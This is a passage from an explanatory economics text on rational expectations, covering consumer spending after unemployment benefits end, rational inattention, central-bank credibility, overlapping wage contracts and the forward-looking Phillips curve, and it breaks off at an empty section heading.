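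In Florida, benefits lasted only four months for most of the period, and spending dropped at month four but was stable at month six. The drop was therefore caused by the end of benefits, not by something else that happens after half a year without work. In New Jersey, many people received their last pay and first benefit cheque in the same week. Average income rose by 10 per cent that month, and spending rose with it, although most of these people could expect their income to fall again the next month.

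#### The explanations that Ganong and Noel reject

Being unable to borrow can explain why a household doesn't spend a raise before it arrives, but it can't explain this drop. A household that expects its income to fall has to save, which takes only a bank account, and everyone in the sample had one. Ganong and Noel simulated a household with no savings and no access to credit, and even that household cut its spending gradually in the months before benefits ended. The real households that used up their benefits had instead drawn down their assets by an average of $1,389 by the time the payments stopped. They also borrowed only about $20 a month on their Chase credit cards, despite having large unused credit lines.

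Ganong and Noel calculate that unexpected failure to find work could explain the fall in spending when benefits end only if the rise in job-finding in the last month of benefits were more than twice as large. They set a household's income at 1.00 in work, 0.83 on benefits and 0.54 after benefits end. About 26 per cent of those still unemployed found a job in the last month of benefits, so a household in that month could expect an average income next month of 0.26 × 1.00 + 0.74 × 0.54, or about 0.66. If it found no job, its income fell by 0.29, from 0.83 to 0.54. It could have foreseen 0.17 of that drop, and the other 0.12 was unexpected.

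People might also have been too optimistic about finding work, which would be a systematic error. In a survey by Johannes Spinnewijn, jobseekers expected on average to find a job in seven weeks and took 23. When Ganong and Noel put that much optimism into their model, households spent too much early on and had to cut back more later, but their spending did not drop suddenly in the month benefits ended.

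They reject two further explanations that economists have used for similar puzzles. One is that planning badly does people so little harm that they don't bother to plan. In that case, spending should follow income less closely when more money is at stake, but it followed income slightly more closely in households that relied more on benefits. The other is that people spend less because they have more time to cook and do things for themselves, as some do after retiring. But the unemployed had no more free time after their benefits ended than before.

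#### What fits the data

The model that fits best contains two kinds of household. About a quarter are strongly present-biased and give everything after the current month roughly half weight, while the rest plan ahead more or less as the standard model assumes. Because the present-biased households search less for jobs, they make up a third of those still unemployed by the last month of benefits. This model had a misfit score of 99, against 350 for the standard model, where lower is better. It also predicted spending in Florida better, with 169 against 406, though Ganong and Noel had not used Florida to estimate it. The Florida result matters because a more flexible model can fit the original data better and still predict worse elsewhere.

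The households in this model mostly make bad choices, but they also make a forecasting error. They forecast their income correctly, but they are naive about their own self-control, so every month they expect to behave better next month than they will. This error is systematic because it goes in the same direction each time, so the default assumption fails here, though not because households forgot the end date.

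The data are not fully conclusive. A version with no forecasting error, in which some people give almost no weight to the future, fits only somewhat worse, at 148. But these people would have to value spending a year from now at about one five-hundredth of spending today, which is far outside earlier estimates.

Some people may not have thought about the date. Ganong and Noel (2017), an earlier draft of *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, said that inattentive consumers could also account for the drop. In the later version, they tried a model by Xavier Gabaix in which people underestimate the loss of income until it happens. It produced a larger drop than the standard model, but still too small a one. This counts against only that model of inattention, and bank records don't show what people expected.

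To apply the forecast test, a state could write to a random half of recipients in their third month, giving the date and size of their last payment. If those people began cutting back earlier than the others, failure to anticipate the date would explain at least part of the problem. If the letter made no difference, self-control would be the better explanation.

### The cost of paying attention

Inattention is difficult to classify because people have only so much attention to give. In *Rational Inattention* (2006), the economist Christopher Sims bases his theory of the same name on the idea that people may leave freely available information unused because they can process only a limited amount. He measures attention as engineers measure the capacity of an internet connection, by how much uncertainty the information removes. He treats information that someone has to create by investigating,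 such as the result of a drug trial, separately because nobody could learn it just by paying more attention.

Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, work through the example of a manager who sets a price without knowing market conditions exactly. Their formula also applies to someone forecasting inflation, if the cost of an error is proportional to its square. Let σ² be the variance of inflation around its normal level, r the cost of errors, and λ the cost of attention. The forecaster chooses how closely to follow the news, and the best choice is

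ξ = 1 − λ/(2rσ²), or zero if that is negative

Here ξ is the share of any change in inflation that shows up, on average, in the forecast. Suppose λ/(2r) is 1. If inflation typically varies by two points, σ² is 4 and ξ is three quarters. When inflation is 4 points above normal, the average forecast is 3 points above, so the average error is +1. If inflation typically varies by only one point, ξ is zero and people ignore the news.

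Anyone who had read the inflation statistics could have predicted the +1 error, but the forecasters could not have predicted it from what they had read. Whether their error was systematic depends on whether information they could have read but didn't counts as information they had. This is harder to decide for a firm with the latest market report unread on its desk than for one whose reports arrive a month late.

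The two tests can't separate the explanations here, because putting the forecast where people can't miss it, for instance on their payslips, both removes the cost of attention and supplies the forecast. Raising the stakes without adding any information can separate them. If people are economising on attention, they should forecast better when errors cost them more. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014), subjects in simple cases adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory predicts.

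I'd count scarce attention as a constraint when people allocate it sensibly, given how much inflation actually varies and what mistakes cost them. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, also describes limited capacity as a constraint, and finds that it can act very much like a cost of adjusting behaviour. Handel and Schwartzstein list rational inattention among the frictions. But scarce attention limits what people can know, whereas a lease limits what they can do with what they know. Scarce attention is consistent with the weak form of rational expectations but not with the strong form.

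People can also misjudge how much attention something deserves. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that their theory works just as well when people start with wrong beliefs, though the mistakes can then be worse. Suppose people think inflation varies by one point when it varies by three. With the numbers above, they will ignore news they ought to follow closely, and because they ignore it, they may not discover their mistake for a long time. This is a failure to anticipate, even though following the news takes effort.

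Scarce attention also poorly explains what happened when benefits ran out. Households had to remember only one date, and by Ganong and Noel's figures, forgetting it meant unexpectedly losing 35 per cent of their income. When they tested Gabaix's model, the best-fitting estimate of the mental effort involved would lead people to ignore only losses of up to about 4 per cent.

### Constraints invented to save a model

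Looking for constraints first is a problem because an economist can always find one. If tenants overpay without a lease, perhaps moving is expensive. If moving is cheap, perhaps they dislike packing. Like Waldmann, Noah Smith complains on Noahpinion that economists protect rational expectations by blaming other assumptions. He also proposes, half in jest, "Smith's Principle", under which any behavioural explanation has a counterpart that fits the data equally well and relies on the cost or structure of information. In the comments, Barkley Rosser replied that the economist George Stigler was making this argument in the 1960s.

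Rosser adds a problem that he credits to Herbert Simon. If thinking takes time and effort, people must decide how long to think, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that their theory describes the outcome of choices people make repeatedly. Someone can work out once what to pay attention to and then keep doing it, or learn it from experience. They accept that the theory is less suited to quick, one-off decisions. This is a significant concession because many households experience a sharp change in inflation or a long spell of unemployment only once or twice.

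They also deny that the theory can explain anything. A single observation can't refute it, because λ is free. If forecasts respond to only a quarter of each change in inflation, some value of λ will produce that. But the same λ must also fit other cases. When ξ is one quarter, λ/(2rσ²) is three quarters. Doubling the stakes halves it to three eighths, so forecasts should respond to five eighths of each change. If they still respond to only a quarter, the economist would have to change λ to keep the theory, and should reject it instead.

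The general remedy is to accept only constraints measured independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Lease end dates, the lengths of wage contracts and bank balances can all be measured this way. An economist who thinks leases delay moves can collect the end dates first, then check whether tenants leave when their leases end. Smith's two explanations may fit the same spending data, but they don't imply the same lease dates or bank balances.

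Less visible obstacles can also be measured independently. The Incidental Economist's *Health insurance for 'humans'* describes a study by Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad of health plan choices at a large employer. They linked each employee's survey answers to the employer's records, so they had evidence of what people knew and how much trouble they expected from a plan, as well as what they chose. Both poor information and expected hassle affected employees' choices.

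Ganong and Noel's study is good evidence that data can overturn the default assumption of no systematic prediction errors. They checked whether a specific constraint, the inability to borrow, could explain the behavior they observed. It could not, because people who cannot borrow can still save. An economist who then proposed some unobserved obstacle to saving would be doing what Smith complains about.

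Even a measured constraint may be the result of an earlier choice. A household with an empty bank account in the month its benefits end cannot keep up its spending. But if it had five months to save and did not, the empty account also needs explaining. The same question arises with a wage contract, because both its length and the date the two sides agreed to it are on record.

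## Announced inflation when everyone can adjust

Suppose inflation has run at 2 per cent for years and, in December, the central bank announces that it will be 10 per cent from January. Everyone believes the bank, and no contract holds anyone to an old wage or price. Since nothing prevents people from adjusting, those who don't must have forecast wrongly or chosen badly.

### What people do if they believe the announcement

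Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and brings the firm $60,000 after the cost of materials. The bank will create enough extra money for firms to raise their prices by 10 per cent instead of 2. If the worker accepted the usual 2 per cent raise, the new pay of $51,000 would buy only what about $46,400 buys now, while the firm's margin would grow from $10,000 to $15,000. Firms would want to hire more people on those terms.

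But the worker has heard the announcement and asks for a 10 per cent raise. The firm can pay $55,000 and keep $11,000, which buys what $10,000 did before. If it refuses, a competitor can offer the same raise and still make its usual profit. The real wage doesn't change, so firms have no reason to hire more people and workers have no reason to work more.

Few people need to follow the news for this to happen. Nelson (1978), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *Rational Expectations—Fresh Ideas that Challenge Some Established Views of Policy Making*, points out that a union's negotiators can forecast for all its members. Where there is no union, a firm will usually match the going rate once a handful of workers leave for better pay. A wage that rises automatically with the price index would work as well as a perfect forecast.

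Lenders make a similar calculation. At 5 per cent interest, a $1,000 loan pays back $1,050 after a year. With 2 per cent inflation, that buys what $1,029 bought at the start, but with 10 per cent inflation it buys only what $955 did. To earn the same real return, lenders ask for $1,132, or 13.2 per cent interest. Borrowing firms can pay that because they will sell their products for 10 per cent more.

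People buy early only if interest rates lag behind the inflation announcement. A $20,000 car will cost $22,000 in a year. If savings still earned 5 per cent, a buyer with $20,000 would have only $21,000 by then, and people would rush to buy now. At 13.2 per cent, the buyer will have about $22,650, enough for the car with $650 left over. Before the announcement, a buyer who planned to wait a year could expect to have $600 left after paying $20,400 for the car. The $650 will buy as much with the higher inflation as the $600 would have bought without it.

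In the simple Phillips curve, output moves by half the forecast error, so when actual and expected inflation are both 10 percent, the output gap is ½(10 − 10), or zero. Sargent (1973) derived the matching result for lending in *Rational Expectations, the Real Rate of Interest, and the Natural Rate*. In his model, foreseen changes in the money supply do not affect the expected real interest rate, and they move the nominal rate only by changing expected inflation.

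### What changes anyway

Workers can ask for a raise and lenders for a higher interest rate, but people get no compensation for inflation on the cash they hold. At 10 per cent inflation, $1,000 in a drawer loses about $91 of its buying power over a year, instead of about $20 at 2 per cent, so people keep less cash and go to the bank more often. If they cut the real value of their cash by 5 per cent in a year, the money supply needs to grow by only about 4.5 per cent that year for prices to rise by 10 per cent. If the central bank let the money supply grow by 10 per cent instead, prices would rise by nearly 16 per cent. So at first, announcing 10 per cent inflation is a different policy from announcing 10 per cent money growth.

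Taxes can also matter. Someone who pays 20 per cent tax on interest used to keep a real return of about 2 per cent. At the new rate they keep about 0.5 per cent, because the tax applies to the whole 13.2 per cent, most of which only makes up for inflation. To rule out such effects, Sargent assumes "super-neutrality", meaning that nothing real changes if all prices, wages, debts and money holdings change in the same proportion. He notes that, as an exception, when people's spending depends directly on the real value of their cash, expected inflation works like a tax on that cash and changes the real interest rate.

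Anyone who lent money at 5 per cent just before the announcement loses, and the borrower gains. The lender's error was large but not systematic. The biggest borrower is often the government. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the US public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so each percentage point of surprise inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion. That was more than the $8 billion the government earned that year through the Federal Reserve by creating money.

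### Forecasters who look only at the past

Now suppose that people have adaptive expectations and close half of their last error each year. Nothing else in the example changes.

| Year | Inflation | Forecast | Error | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | +8 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | +4 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | +2 | 1 |

The bank gets a three-year boom, then a smaller one. By the end of the third year, workers whose raises match their inflation forecasts have lost about 12 per cent of their real wage.

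This result requires people to ignore the announcement. The adaptive formula contains only past inflation and past forecasts, so it produces the same table whether or not the bank announces the policy. If the bank told nobody, the table might fairly describe how sensible people adjust to the change. But after a believed announcement, anyone could have calculated all three errors in December, so all three are systematic, including the first.

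Nelson argues that the usual accounts of how governments stimulate an economy rely on the same inattention, from lenders as well as workers. When the central bank lowers interest rates so that firms will borrow to build factories, the policy works only if lenders don't notice that faster money growth will raise prices before they are repaid.

He also reports a simulation by Paul Anderson, an economist at the Minneapolis bank, which used a small model of the US economy from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The simulation started in early 1960, with unemployment at 5.8 per cent, inflation at 2 per cent and the money supply growing by 6 per cent a year. In the original model, unemployment fell to nearly 4 per cent within five quarters and inflation rose by about half a percentage point. When Anderson made the model's price expectations rational, unemployment was still around 5 per cent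 after five quarters and inflation had reached 8.5 per cent.

Most of the boom therefore came from the forecasting rule, though unemployment fell somewhat even without it. The simulation is not evidence of how Americans actually forecast inflation in 1960. People would also be right to ignore an announcement if the central bank's past announcements had nothing to do with what it later did.

### Half-believed announcements

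Credibility is how strongly people believe that the bank will carry out an announced policy. Suppose the bank announces that it will raise inflation from 2 to 10 per cent, and people think it is equally likely to go ahead or back down. They expect 6 per cent inflation. If the bank goes ahead, inflation is 4 points above the forecast and output is 2 per cent above normal. If it backs down, inflation stays at 2 per cent, but that is 4 points below the forecast, so output is 2 per cent below normal.

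More generally, if people give the announcement a probability p, they expect 2 + 8p. Their error is 8(1 − p) if the bank keeps its word and −8p if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these cancel:

p × 8(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 8p = 0

So the forecast is unbiased beforehand for any p, provided p is the right probability. Afterwards it looks one-sided, because the bank delivered the 10 per cent it announced while the public expected 6. Someone who studies the episode later may conclude that the public wasn't listening. The error can also repeat. If people think each year that there is an even chance the bank will give up, and it never does, they will expect 6 per cent and be 4 points too low every year.

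To find out whether such errors are systematic, an economist has to include the announcements that banks abandoned. If banks carry out half of their announcements, people who give even odds are right on average. If banks carry out nine in ten and people still give even odds, the average error is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4, or 3.2 points, and people could have avoided it by checking how often banks had carried out past announcements.

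Growing trust can produce the same forecasts as adaptive forecasting. People whose belief in the bank rose from almost zero to a half and then to three quarters would expect 2, 6 and 8 per cent, as in the table. But if the bank had a good record, people who judge announcements by that record would expect close to 10 per cent at once, while adaptive forecasters would still start at 2.

### Sargent and Wallace's result

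Central banks often try to follow a pattern, such as creating more money whenever the economy is weak, rather than make a single announcement. Sargent and Wallace (1974), in *"Rational" Expectations, the Optimal Monetary Instrument and the Optimal Money Supply Rule*, showed that in a fairly conventional model such patterns have no effect on output if people have rational expectations. Economists call this the policy-ineffectiveness proposition.

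Suppose the bank adds 4 points of inflation in any year that follows a recession. People know this rule and can see the recession as well as the bank can, so they expect 6 per cent inflation the next year. When inflation is 6 per cent, the extra inflation does not help the recovery. If the bank misses its target and inflation comes out at 7, output is half a per cent higher than it would have been, and if inflation comes out at 5, output is half a per cent lower.

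To show this for any rule, add a disturbance uₜ to the Phillips curve for everything else that moves output, such as a bad harvest:

output gapₜ = a(πₜ − πᵉₜ) + uₜ

Then take the average to be expected given what people knew the year before. Under rational expectations, the expected forecast error is zero, which leaves

E(output gapₜ | Iₜ₋₁) = E(uₜ | Iₜ₋₁)

The bank's rule no longer appears in the equation for output, so the bank cannot use a known rule to raise average output or offset a recession. It can still change the average inflation rate or make inflation more erratic.

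Recessions often last for several years, which seems inconsistent with errors that nobody can predict. Sargent's 1973 paper deals with this by letting one error affect output for several years, for instance because firms adjust their production slowly. A surprise has lasting effects on output, but the foreseen part of policy still doesn't affect it. Sargent also found that the main results hold when people know much less than the economist, as long as they know past prices and use them rationally.

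The proposition needs some strong assumptions. Policy must affect output only through forecast errors, and the bank must not react to anything the public doesn't know. The result does not cover policies that change incentives, such as a tax on hiring, as Sargent notes in his Econlib entry. Wages and prices must also adjust freely. *Long-Term Contracts, Rational Expectations, and the Optimal Money Supply Rule* (Fischer, 1977) argues that active monetary policy can affect output when contracts fix wages in advance, even if expectations are rational. *Variance-Minimizing Monetary Policies with Lagged Price Adjustment and Rational Expectations* (Green and Honkapohja) similarly finds that the choice of money rule matters when prices adjust with a lag. According to a Reed College course text, few economists still believe that expected changes in the money supply have no real effects.

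Sargent and Wallace also had a less noticed result: in the same model, nothing determines the price level if the bank sets an interest rate without regard to the amount of money. If everyone expects prices to be 5 per cent higher, they need 5 per cent more money, and the bank supplies it to keep the interest rate where it is. McCallum (1980), in *Price Level Determinacy with an Interest Rate Policy Rule and Rational Expectations*, showed that the problem disappears if the bank gives even a little weight to a target for money when it sets the rate. So in this model, a bank that announces 10 per cent inflation also needs a way of steering towards it, because expectations alone could support other inflation rates equally well.

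### Why a bank's promises may not be believable

So far the bank's intentions have been a matter of guesswork. Barro and Gordon, building on an example by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, worked out what people should expect if they know what the bank wants. In their model the bank has the same aims as the public. It dislikes inflation, but it would like output to be above normal, because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone. A surprise also reduces the real value of the government's debt. The cost that the bank wants to keep low is

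z = (h/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where h measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit from each point of surprise. Both are positive.

People form their forecast first. The bank then takes πᵉ as given and chooses π. One more point of inflation adds hπ to the cost of inflation and brings a benefit of b, so the bank stops where the two are equal:

π = b/h

People can do the same calculation, so they expect inflation of b/h. The surprise is zero, output is normal, and the cost is b²/(2h). If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the cost would be zero.

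With h = 1 and b = 10, the possibilities are as follows.

| People expect | Bank delivers | Surprise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | +10 | −50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 100 |

If people expected zero inflation, the bank would do better by delivering 10 per cent, so they don't expect zero. Once they expect 10, delivering zero would cause a slump, which would be worse for the bank than the inflation. The bank therefore ends up with 10 per cent inflation and no extra output, even though everyone, including the bank, would prefer zero. People would believe an announcement of 10 per cent at once, but not one of 2 per cent, because at 2 per cent the bank would lose about 2 and gain 10 from another point of inflation.

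In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1983) assume instead that the bank wants unemployment below its natural rate, the rate that prevails when people forecast correctly. When the natural rate is higher, the bank gains more from surprise inflation, so it produces more inflation. The bank therefore creates more money when unemployment is high, as the Federal Reserve seemed to do after the Second World War, but in the model the extra money does not change unemployment.

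A bank may avoid surprise inflation if it has to deal with the public again next year. In their paper on reputation, Barro and Gordon assume that if the bank delivers more inflation than people expected, people stop trusting it for one year and expect inflation of b/h. In the numerical example, the bank gains 50 now by breaking a promise of zero inflation and loses 50 next year. Since the bank cares somewhat less about next year, it would break the promise, so people will not believe it.

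They may believe a less ambitious one. If the bank promises inflation of m, breaking the promise gains it ½(10 − m)² now and costs it ½(100 − m²) next year. Let q be the weight the bank gives next year's costs relative to this year's. The bank keeps its word if

m ≥ 10(1 − q)/(1 + q)

When q is 0.9, the lowest inflation promise it will keep is about 0.5 per cent. When q is 0.5, perhaps because an election is near, the lowest is 3.3 per cent.

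The one-year punishment is arbitrary. Barro and Gordon say punishments of other lengths would also be consistent with rational expectations, and each length gives a different lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise. In the Econlib entry, Sargent concludes more generally that people's preferences and the economy's technology don't determine whether a country has high or low inflation, because reputation matters independently. The theory also relies on inflation being costly, and Barro and Gordon admit that economists have no very convincing explanation of why it is. If h were close to zero, the bank would choose enormous inflation.

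The argument is still a useful answer to anyone who thinks a government can gain from people's predictable errors. In this case people make no errors, but the possibility of fooling them still leaves everyone worse off.

### A public that misreads cause and effect

In Barro and Gordon's model, the public understands the economy perfectly. Spiegler (2016), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, asks what happens if people have plenty of data but are wrong about what causes what. In his model, the public thinks that the bank's policy and output both affect inflation but that policy doesn't affect output. In fact, surprise inflation changes output.

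His example works with the numbers used so far. Each year the bank chooses either a calm policy, which always gives 2 per cent inflation, or an expansionary one, which gives 10 per cent half the time and 2 per cent otherwise. People see which policy the bank has chosen before they forecast. In expansionary years, average inflation is 6 per cent, so that is the rational forecast. Suppose the bank tosses a coin each year to choose its policy, and that people expect 4 per cent in expansionary years. Output then follows this pattern, apart from very small disturbances:

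| Policy | Share of years | Inflation | Forecast | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | ½ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Expansionary | ¼ | 10 | 4 | +3 |
| Expansionary | ¼ | 2 | 4 | −1 |

People notice that, under the expansionary policy, inflation is 10 per cent when output is high and 2 per cent otherwise. Since they think policy doesn't affect output, they forecast inflation using how often output is high over all years, which is one in four, and expect 2 + ¼ × 8, or 4 per cent. This forecast leads to the same inflation rates and the same frequency of high output, so people keep making it. But in expansionary years output is high half the time, so they underestimate inflation by 2 points on average. Over all years, the average error is 1 point and output averages half a per cent above normal.

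A predictable bank cannot do this. If it always chose the expansionary policy, output would be high in half of all years, and people would correctly expect 6 per cent. If the bank cares only about output, its best strategy is the coin toss. That strategy is hard to stick to, because in any given year the expansionary policy raises average output and the calm one doesn't. But if the bank chooses the expansionary policy every year, it loses the advantage.

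Most misunderstandings do not bias people's average inflation forecasts. For example, Spiegler proves that people who wrongly think policy affects output, which then affects inflation, still forecast inflation correctly on average. A causal model can bias average forecasts only if it contains two direct causes of the same thing and no direct link between those causes. Even then, the bias disappears if the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that many economic models assume.

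The error in the example is systematic by the usual definition, since anyone who averaged past inflation in expansionary years would get 6 per cent instead of 4. Spiegler assumes that nobody does this calculation, which is easier to believe of households than of banks and professional forecasters. But he does give a specific reason for an error in a specific direction, as the default assumption requires. That reason doesn't apply to the announcement of 10 per cent, because people in his model have nothing to misread when the central bank delivers the same inflation every year.

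## Announced inflation when some wages and prices are fixed

People still believe the announcement of 10 per cent inflation in this example, but workers sign two-year pay contracts, half of them each December. Contracts signed a year ago give a 2 per cent raise this year, because everyone then expected 2 per cent inflation. Contracts signed now, after the announcement, give 10 per cent. Average wages rise by 6 per cent and prices by 10 per cent, so the average real wage falls by about 4 per cent. Labour becomes cheaper for firms with old contracts, so they hire more people and output rises above normal.

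Nobody is mistaken about inflation now. Workers on old contracts know their pay will buy about 7 per cent less this year, but they can't renegotiate until next December.

### Old forecasts in current contracts

These workers' forecast was wrong by 8 points, but the error was not systematic, because nothing they knew when they signed suggested 10 per cent inflation. Their contract, like the tenant's lease, limits what they can do.

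With two-year contracts, the simple Phillips curve has to include two forecasts:

output gapₜ = ½a(πₜ − E(πₜ | Iₜ₋₁)) + ½a(πₜ − E(πₜ | Iₜ₋₂))

The first bracket is the error in the new contracts and the second is the error in the old ones. If a is one half, as before, output is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 8, or 2 per cent above normal. That is half the first-year boom when the public ignored the announcement. A year later, every contract has been signed since the announcement, so both brackets are zero and output is back to normal.

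Fischer used a model of this kind to show where Sargent and Wallace's policy-ineffectiveness result breaks down. Taking the average to be expected given last year's information removes the first bracket, as it did in their model, but the second leaves

½a(E(πₜ | Iₜ₋₁) − E(πₜ | Iₜ₋₂))

This is the amount by which the past year's news has changed the inflation forecast. The old contracts cannot be adjusted for that news, but the central bank can respond to it, so its rule for responding affects output even though everyone knows the rule.

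In Fischer's version, a real wage 1 per cent lower raises output by 1 per cent. Suppose people suddenly decide to hold more cash, so that spending would fall by 4 per cent if prices stayed the same, and that half of this fall lasts into a second year. Because the shock is unexpected, prices and output are each 2 per cent below normal in the first year. By December everyone knows that spending will be 2 per cent short next year. Workers who sign contracts then accept slightly lower pay, but the rest are still on contracts from before the shock. If the central bank does nothing, output in the second year is about 0.7 per cent below normal. If it follows a known rule of replacing the missing 2 per cent with new money, prices and output are both normal. Had all contracts lasted one year, output would have recovered in the second year under either policy.

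The bank in this example knows nothing that the public doesn't. Fischer called secret information a "weak reed" to rest the case for active policy on, because people can often infer it from what the bank does. In his model, effective policy "does not require anyone to be fooled".

After a bad harvest, the bank can steady output only by letting prices rise further, which cuts the real wages of workers on old contracts. Tying pay to prices protects them only partly. If inflation jumps from 2 to 10 per cent, a clause that raises pay by last year's inflation gives them only 2 per cent that year. Fischer worked out that a clause that fully cancelled the effect of policy would have to take account of past money, prices, output and wages, and he knew of no such contract.

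Fischer did not explain why people sign long contracts, beyond suggesting that negotiating is costly. He also warned that contracts would change if the bank exploited them. A bank that raised inflation every time workers had signed would cause errors that workers could predict, so they would ask for more pay or shorter contracts. The model therefore supports a bank that responds to news, but not one that tries to keep output permanently high.

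When inflation comes down, existing contracts reduce output. If half the contracts provide for 10 per cent raises and the central bank delivers the 2 per cent inflation it has just announced, the average real wage rises by about 4 per cent, and output falls 2 per cent below normal. In *Contracts, Credibility, and Disinflation*, Fischer assumed that people believe such announcements at once, and concluded that an immediate disinflation would still reduce output in an economy with long-term labour contracts.

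### From fooled workers to slow prices

In Friedman's model, workers overestimate what their wages will buy, while in Fischer's they know what their wages will buy but have already signed contracts that set those wages. In both models, real wages have to fall for output to rise.

Wages and prices often don't adjust right away. In *The Inexorable and Mysterious Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment* (2000), N. Gregory Mankiw recalls learning as a student that wages adjust slowly, so a cut in the money supply lowers prices, raises real wages and leads firms to lay people off. He calls this story "patently false" because real wages do not rise in recessions as it predicts, which John Dunlop had pointed out in 1938. Mankiw came to think that firms lay people off because they cannot sell all they want to at the prices they charge.

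That explanation works only if firms have some power over their prices. Suppose a café sells coffee for $4 a cup. Each extra cup costs $2 to make, so the owner would like to sell more at that price. If spending in the town rises by 5 per cent and the owner leaves the price alone, the café sells more coffee and takes on staff, even if it has to pay them slightly more. The owner and the staff need not have misjudged anything for this to happen.

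In 1977, Edmund Phelps and John Taylor independently reached a conclusion similar to Fischer's, but most of their paper relies on prices that firms set in advance, not on wages. In their model, the central bank can affect output because it can respond to news before firms revise their prices. Taylor later studied overlapping wage contracts in *Aggregate Dynamics and Staggered Contracts* (1980). Fischer's contracts can set a different wage for each year, whereas Taylor's fix a single wage for the whole period. Each group of workers has to consider what the others have already agreed, so a disturbance can affect output even after every contract that predates it has expired.

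There is good evidence that prices change slowly. When Alan Blinder asked American firms how often they changed the prices of their main products, the median answer was once a year.

### Calvo pricing and the forward-looking Phillips curve

If firms change prices at different times, calculating average inflation requires tracking when each firm last changed its price. In 1983, Guillermo Calvo simplified this by assuming that each firm has the same chance of changing its price in any period, however long ago it last did so. Mankiw admits that the assumption is not entirely realistic, but it makes the algebra much easier.

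Suppose a share s of firms can change their prices each quarter. If s = 1/4, a price lasts a year on average. Prices are in logarithms, so differences between them are roughly percentages, and yₜ is the output gap. The model has three parts.

The first is the price a firm would choose if it could change it at any time:

p*ₜ = pₜ + cyₜ

Here pₜ is the average price across all firms, and c measures how much more a firm wants to charge, relative to other firms, when output is high and its costs are up.

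The second is the price that a firm chooses when its turn comes. It has to be a compromise between the price it wants now and the prices it will want later, with less weight on the distant future because the firm will probably have had another turn by then:

xₜ = sp*ₜ + (1 − s)Eₜxₜ₊₁

Eₜ means the forecast given everything firms know in quarter t.

The third is the average price, which combines the new prices with the old ones:

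pₜ = sxₜ + (1 − s)pₜ₋₁

Rearranging the third equation gives xₜ − pₜ = ((1 − s)/s)πₜ, where πₜ is now inflation per quarter. When s is one quarter, a firm that changes its price sets it above the average price by three times quarterly inflation. That is 7.5 per cent above the average when inflation is 10 per cent a year, or about 2.5 per cent a quarter, and 1.5 per cent above when inflation is 2 per cent a year. The firm knows that its price will be too high at first and too low after about three quarters.

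Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives the forward-looking Phillips curve, which economists call the New Keynesian Phillips curve:

πₜ = Eₜπₜ₊₁ + kyₜ, where k = cs²/(1 − s)

In the older curve, inflation depends on what people expected it to be this period. In the newer curve, it depends on what firms now expect it to be next period, because a firm that sets its price today may be unable to change it next period. Output can differ from normal even if every forecast is correct.

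### A boom from falling inflation

The forward-looking curve has the odd implication that output is above normal whenever firms expect inflation to fall. Suppose everyone knows that inflation will fall from 10 to 2 per cent in steps of two points a year and then stay there. Let k be 1 and each period be a year. The output gap is then this year's inflation minus next year's. In a backward-looking curve, where people expect last year's inflation to continue, the gap is this year's inflation minus last year's.

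| Year | Inflation | Output gap, forward-looking | Output gap, backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | +2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The same fall in inflation brings a four-year boom on the forward-looking curve and a four-year slump on the other. The forward-looking curve also implies that a plan to raise inflation gradually from 2 to 10 per cent would put output 2 per cent below normal if people believed it, whereas with Fischer's contracts an announced rise brings a boom.

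Ball (1990) showed in *Credible Disinflation with Staggered Price Setting*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1994, that this also happens without Calvo's random timing. In his model, each firm fixes its price for exactly one year, and firms' price changes are spread evenly over the year. Money has been growing steadily when the central bank announces that money growth will decline to zero at a constant pace, and everyone believes the announcement. Carlson, in *Output effects of disinflation with staggered price setting*, reports Ball's finding that output rises if money growth takes more than 0.68 of a year, or about eight months, to reach zero.

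Carlson reworks the argument with two groups of firms that take turns to fix prices for two periods. The simplest case fits in a few lines. Let each period be half a year, let output be mₜ − pₜ, where mₜ is the money supply, and suppose each firm wants its price to match the money supply. A firm setting a price for two periods chooses the average of mₜ and mₜ₊₁. Half of current prices date from this period and half from the last one, so

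pₜ = ¼mₜ₋₁ + ½mₜ + ¼mₜ₊₁

output gapₜ = ¼(money growth now − money growth next period)

If money grows by 5 per cent every half-year, output is normal. If the bank announces that growth will slow by one point every half-year, starting with the next one, output immediately rises to a quarter of a per cent above normal. Firms raise prices by less because they foresee the slowdown, but the money supply is still growing at the old rate, so people can buy more. Output stays at that level until money growth reaches zero.

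An unannounced halt has the opposite effect. Firms that set prices half a year earlier had allowed for 5 per cent more money, so the average price is 1.25 per cent too high and output is 1.25 per cent too low until those firms reset their prices.

Ball concluded that "quick disinflations cause booms" when people believe the policy, though Carlson calls this a bit of an overstatement. The finding was still awkward, because economists had adopted slow price adjustment to explain how policy moves output, and actual disinflations have usually come with recessions. Ball inferred that slow price adjustment alone does not explain why disinflation reduces output.

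### Doubt and the demand for money

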